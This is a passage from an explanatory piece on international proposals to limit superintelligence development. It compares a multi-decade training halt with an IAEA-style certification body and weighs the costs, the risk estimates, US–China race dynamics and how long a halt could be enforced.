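Scher and colleagues consider the alternative worse because they expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and that one to ten people might control it. They also argue that a small council can react quickly and that the United States and China would not accept being outvoted. If they are right about the danger, this is a reasonable case for giving the two countries a large role, but it doesn't justify denying other members a vote on changes to their own duties.

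The certification plan by Trager and colleagues takes a middle course. It would reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, and include other states, technical experts and civil society. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the international body would collect fewer secrets. Decisions would be slower, however, and the leading states might use their seats to weaken the standards.

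### What limits would cost, and how long they could last

A halt would forgo some of the medical, scientific and economic gains that more capable AI could bring. Scher and colleagues accept this, and also that the United States would lose its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Their draft lets people keep using existing models and allows exceptions for specialised systems, such as medical tools and self-driving cars. That would preserve many current benefits, but the most valuable future systems might be the general ones the draft bans.

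They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the cost of a halt, since governments routinely spend money to prevent much smaller dangers. The argument depends largely on whether the risk is that high. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government that thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably prefer the certification plan's licensing and testing to a halt.

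Others object that rivals will never stop. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people began signing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good argument against the United States pausing alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes China, whose government could order Alibaba to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

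Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger considerably but might not be enough. A short pause could suffice if AI systems did much of the safety research, but people would have to trust those systems first.

A long halt would have to survive changes of government in the United States, new leaders in China and steady temptation to cheat. The draft covers the training of new models but not the use of existing ones. If developers had already built a model that could do much of the work of improving AI, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of ending the agreement and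 building superintelligence themselves.
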